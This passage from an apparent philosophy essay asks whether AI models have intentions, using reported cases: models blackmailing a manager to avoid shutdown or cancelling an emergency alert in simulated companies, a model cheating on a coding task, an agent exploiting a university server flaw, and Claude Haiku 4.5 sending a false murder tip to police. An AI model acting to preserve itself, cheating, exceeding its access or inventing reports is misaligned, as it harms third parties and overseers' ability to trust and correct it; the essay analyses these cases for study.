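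These findings show that people attribute intentions too readily, but not that every such attribution is wrong, and Freire and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The dispute is sharpest over whether a model means anything by its words. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who tells you something intends you to believe it, and intends you to do so partly because you recognize that intention. Bender and her colleagues held that a language model produces text without any such intention. Freire and colleagues discuss Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's point that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with the early chatbot ELIZA but survives long exchanges with a modern model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more consistent system might only make the illusion last longer.

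The tests on GPT-4 provide a little evidence about Grice's first requirement. When a user with a possible heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about the aspirin instead. So its response depended on what the user still needed to be told. The exchange doesn't show whether GPT-4 also aimed to have its intention recognized. If Grice was right, it is easier to show that a model has an aim than to show that it means something by what it writes.

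Some philosophers would say that any meaning or aim in a machine comes from the people who built it. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) describes a narrow view of agency, which he associates with Davidson. On this view, the relevant states must arise within the system itself, and the AI systems of the time didn't qualify. On a broad view, even a single cell is an agent. Longin prefers a scale with several kinds of agency between these two views.

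The narrow view is more convincing for programs in which people wrote every rule by hand than for trained models. Gurnee and Tegmark found units in a trained model that stand for places, and nobody programmed those units. GPT-4 got the aim of eliciting "banana" from its instructions, but employees also get aims from instructions and can still intend to achieve them.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

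In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models in situations where their instructions conflicted with the plans of the company using them. According to The Decoder, each model worked as an email agent in a simulated company, with access to sensitive messages and no human oversight. In one scenario, the messages showed that a manager was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Of the top models that Fortune (2025) compared, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%.

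In a more extreme version, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced replacement and their goal also conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic called this version "extremely contrived".

A rate of 79% is too high for blackmail in this scenario to have been a rare accident of sampling, but it doesn't show what the blackmail was for. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition, an experimenter would leave the affair in the messages but guarantee that the company would keep the model running. If the threats stopped, that would be evidence that the model had made them to avoid being replaced.

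The models might also have been playing a role familiar from fiction, since an AI that discovers a guilty secret just before its shutdown sounds like the start of a thriller. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

This explanation concerns where the behaviour came from, and people also learn ways of acting from stories. A better test of whether a model is only imitating a story would be to offer it a dull but effective alternative, such as a form for postponing its replacement. A model trying to stay in operation should use the form, while one continuing a thriller should make the threat.

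According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic changed the behaviour by training newer models on documents explaining the principles it wanted Claude to follow, and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably under stress. Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models blackmailed no one in the tests and achieved perfect scores. They may have acquired different aims, or only learned how an AI should behave in scenes of this kind.

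Tests in other situations help to decide between these possibilities. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog later invented new situations in which a failure would plausibly do harm, ran models through simulations of them, and again found behaviour that concerned them. A perfect score on the original tests is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do in other situations.

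### Labels on internal states

If a model's behaviour leaves its aim unclear, researchers can look inside it. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every number in the calculation, change some of them and rerun the same conversation.

Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* describes tests on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It drafted a plan for blackmail. In another, it cheated on a coding task by using a workaround. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity that they labelled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made both blackmail and cheating more likely.

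A common way to find such a pattern begins with two sets of texts, for example stories about desperate people and stories about calm people. At any given stage of its calculation, the model represents a text by a list of thousands of numbers, h. Researchers average these lists for each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h for desperate stories − average of h for calm stories.

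Researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern v is present in a new conversation. To test whether v affects behaviour, they use steering, which means adding a multiple of v while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv.

With this method, the label comes from the people who sorted the stories. Suppose 90% of the desperate stories mention a deadline and only 10% of the calm ones do. A pattern that tracks only deadlines will classify 90% of the stories correctly, and people could easily mistake it for a representation of desperation. Steering would show that the pattern has effects, but not that the label is right, since strengthening a representation of deadlines could also lead a model to cut corners on a coding task.

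Researchers can test whether a pattern labeled "desperation" tracks desperation or only deadlines by using stories about desperate people without deadlines and calm people with deadlines. A pattern that tracks deadlines would mislabel every story. Labels sometimes fail in new cases. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two published methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal states and found that they failed to generalize in very basic ways, for example to statements containing "not". Similarly, programs that decoded human volunteers' intentions in one context failed in another.

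Even a correct label may not name an intention. Desperation might make someone more likely to resort to blackmail, but it is not an aim. The labels "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" come closer to naming intentions. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's researchers had linked them to internal signals in Claude Mythos Preview, and that the signals did not always show in the model's answers.

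A signal for concealment could mean that the model is hiding something, or only that it is processing the idea of hiding something, as it would when summarizing a spy novel. The first would involve an intention to conceal, while the second requires only intentionality, meaning that the signal is about concealment. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare the signal in a model that has broken a rule with that in one summarizing the novel. They could also suppress the signal. If the model then reported what it had done but could still summarize the novel, that would be good evidence that the signal was part of an intention to conceal.

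### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

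The message offered information about the case and continued, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street that appeared on the page and asked the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

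Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that, judging from the transcript, Anthropic thought Claude was creating example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company said that further analysis might change its view. According to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, it also warned that nobody can reliably establish a model's motives from its own explanations alone. So we can't settle whether Claude meant to deceive anyone just by asking it Anscombe's question, "Why?"

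Whether Claude acted intentionally depends on how the action is described. The best-supported description is "completing an example task". Claude had instructions to do this, and the message suited the page, since it used the street name and the form was for tips. If the guidance Frankfurt required is enough for an intention, Claude plausibly intended to complete the task.

"Submitting the form" also has some support, because submitting is an ordinary way to finish such a task and the instructions allowed it. But we can't assume that Claude intended it. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic had asked the same model to stop before finally submitting a form. The model submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. It pressed the button intentionally but did not intend to make a final submission.

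It is less clear that Claude intended to give the police false information. Claude had no memory of a street in Philadelphia, so the statement was false, and the page made clear what the form was for. But to have that intention, Claude would also have had to treat the message as something real investigators might read and rely on, and the published details don't establish that it did.

The details of the message are evidence against describing Claude as "trying to deceive the police". Claude mentioned someone "matching the description", but the page described no suspect. Claude also asked the police to make contact but left the contact fields blank. Someone who wanted to mislead detectives would probably have invented a description and a way to reach the witness. The message reads more like a typical tip, written without much regard for whether it would work. This is far from proof, since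 people who try to deceive can be careless too.

Anthropic could get better evidence by running the task many times on an offline copy of the page and changing one thing at a time. Two possible aims lead to different predictions:

| Change | If Claude aimed to complete an example task | If Claude aimed to mislead the police |
|---|---|---|
| An unsent draft counts as completing the task | It leaves the form unsent | It sends the form anyway |
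| A notice says that nobody will read the tips | It sends the form as before | It has no reason to send the form |
| The page asks about a lost cat instead of a murder | It invents a sighting of the cat | It has no reason to invent anything |

The first change guarantees the outcome without the action, which directly applies Ward and colleagues' definition. If Claude submitted the form in all three cases, neither aim would explain the submission. Perhaps Claude submits almost any form it has filled in, in which case it may not have intended anything by submitting this one.

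Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits another case, in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run the calculation. It fits the false tip much less well, because nothing was stopping Claude from completing the task and no instruction prohibited sending the form.

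According to Search Engine Journal, the police department objected that an AI system had passed off invented information as coming from someone who knew about a murder. This objection holds whatever Claude intended, because the invented tip could have wasted investigators' time even if Claude's only aim was to produce an example.

### What would have the intention

If something intended to complete the example task, it is unclear what that thing was. The name "Claude Haiku 4.5" could refer to the weights, that particular run of the model, a character called Claude, or the model together with its browser and instructions.

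The weights are unlikely to be what has the intentions. They are stored numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next, and many conversations may use them at once. One user may ask the model to argue for a motion while another asks it to argue against. If the weights had the intentions, they would intend to win the debate for both sides. On Bratman's view that would be irrational, but neither conversation is irrational. The weights are better described as giving each conversation the ability to form aims, much as Anna's long-term abilities allow her to make plans without containing her plan to catch the six o'clock train.

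A single conversation avoids this difficulty. GPT-4 had the aim of eliciting "banana" only in the conversations where it had that instruction. The accumulated text can also carry a plan from one step to the next. The aim normally ends with the conversation unless something preserves it, such as notes that the model reads next time. Some systems are active only when someone prompts them, and List compares these to hibernating animals, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

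A third candidate is the character. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) discusses a perspective on which Claude is something like a character in an AI-generated story. This suits the case of Alex, the email assistant, which was a role the researchers had written for the model. We don't usually think that a character's intentions belong to anyone real. For example, a novelist can write that a butler plans to poison a duke without any real person having that plan.

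Unlike the butler, who can't act outside the novel, a model with an email account can send the threat. If an internal state that represents what Alex wants also determines which messages the model sends, that state functions partly as an intention, even though Alex is fictional. Saying that Alex intends the blackmail then seems to differ mostly in wording from saying that the system intends it while playing Alex. Prediction depends on whether the aim would persist if the role changed. An aim that disappears when the model plays an assistant named Sam belonged to the role of Alex, while one that persists belongs to something the two roles have in common.

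List argues that if an AI has free will, it belongs to the agent, which is the high-level system that the hardware and software implement together. The computer itself doesn't acquire free will by running an AI program, just as a brain doesn't have free will when considered as a physical organ. He and Philip Pettit have similarly argued that a company can be an agent although it consists of many people.

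Which parts count as the system depends on the action. A model and a conversation are enough to suggest breakfast. But the weights of Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have sent anything to the police without a browser, and the model would have had no example task to complete without its instructions. The best candidate for the system that intended to send the tip is therefore the run on 18 July, made up of the model, its instructions, the text it had accumulated and the tools it was using. The people who wrote the instructions were not part of that system, and nothing suggests that they intended to send the police a tip. The run had probably ended long before anyone at Anthropic read the transcript, so the system that asked the police to get in touch would no longer have existed even if they had taken the tip seriously.
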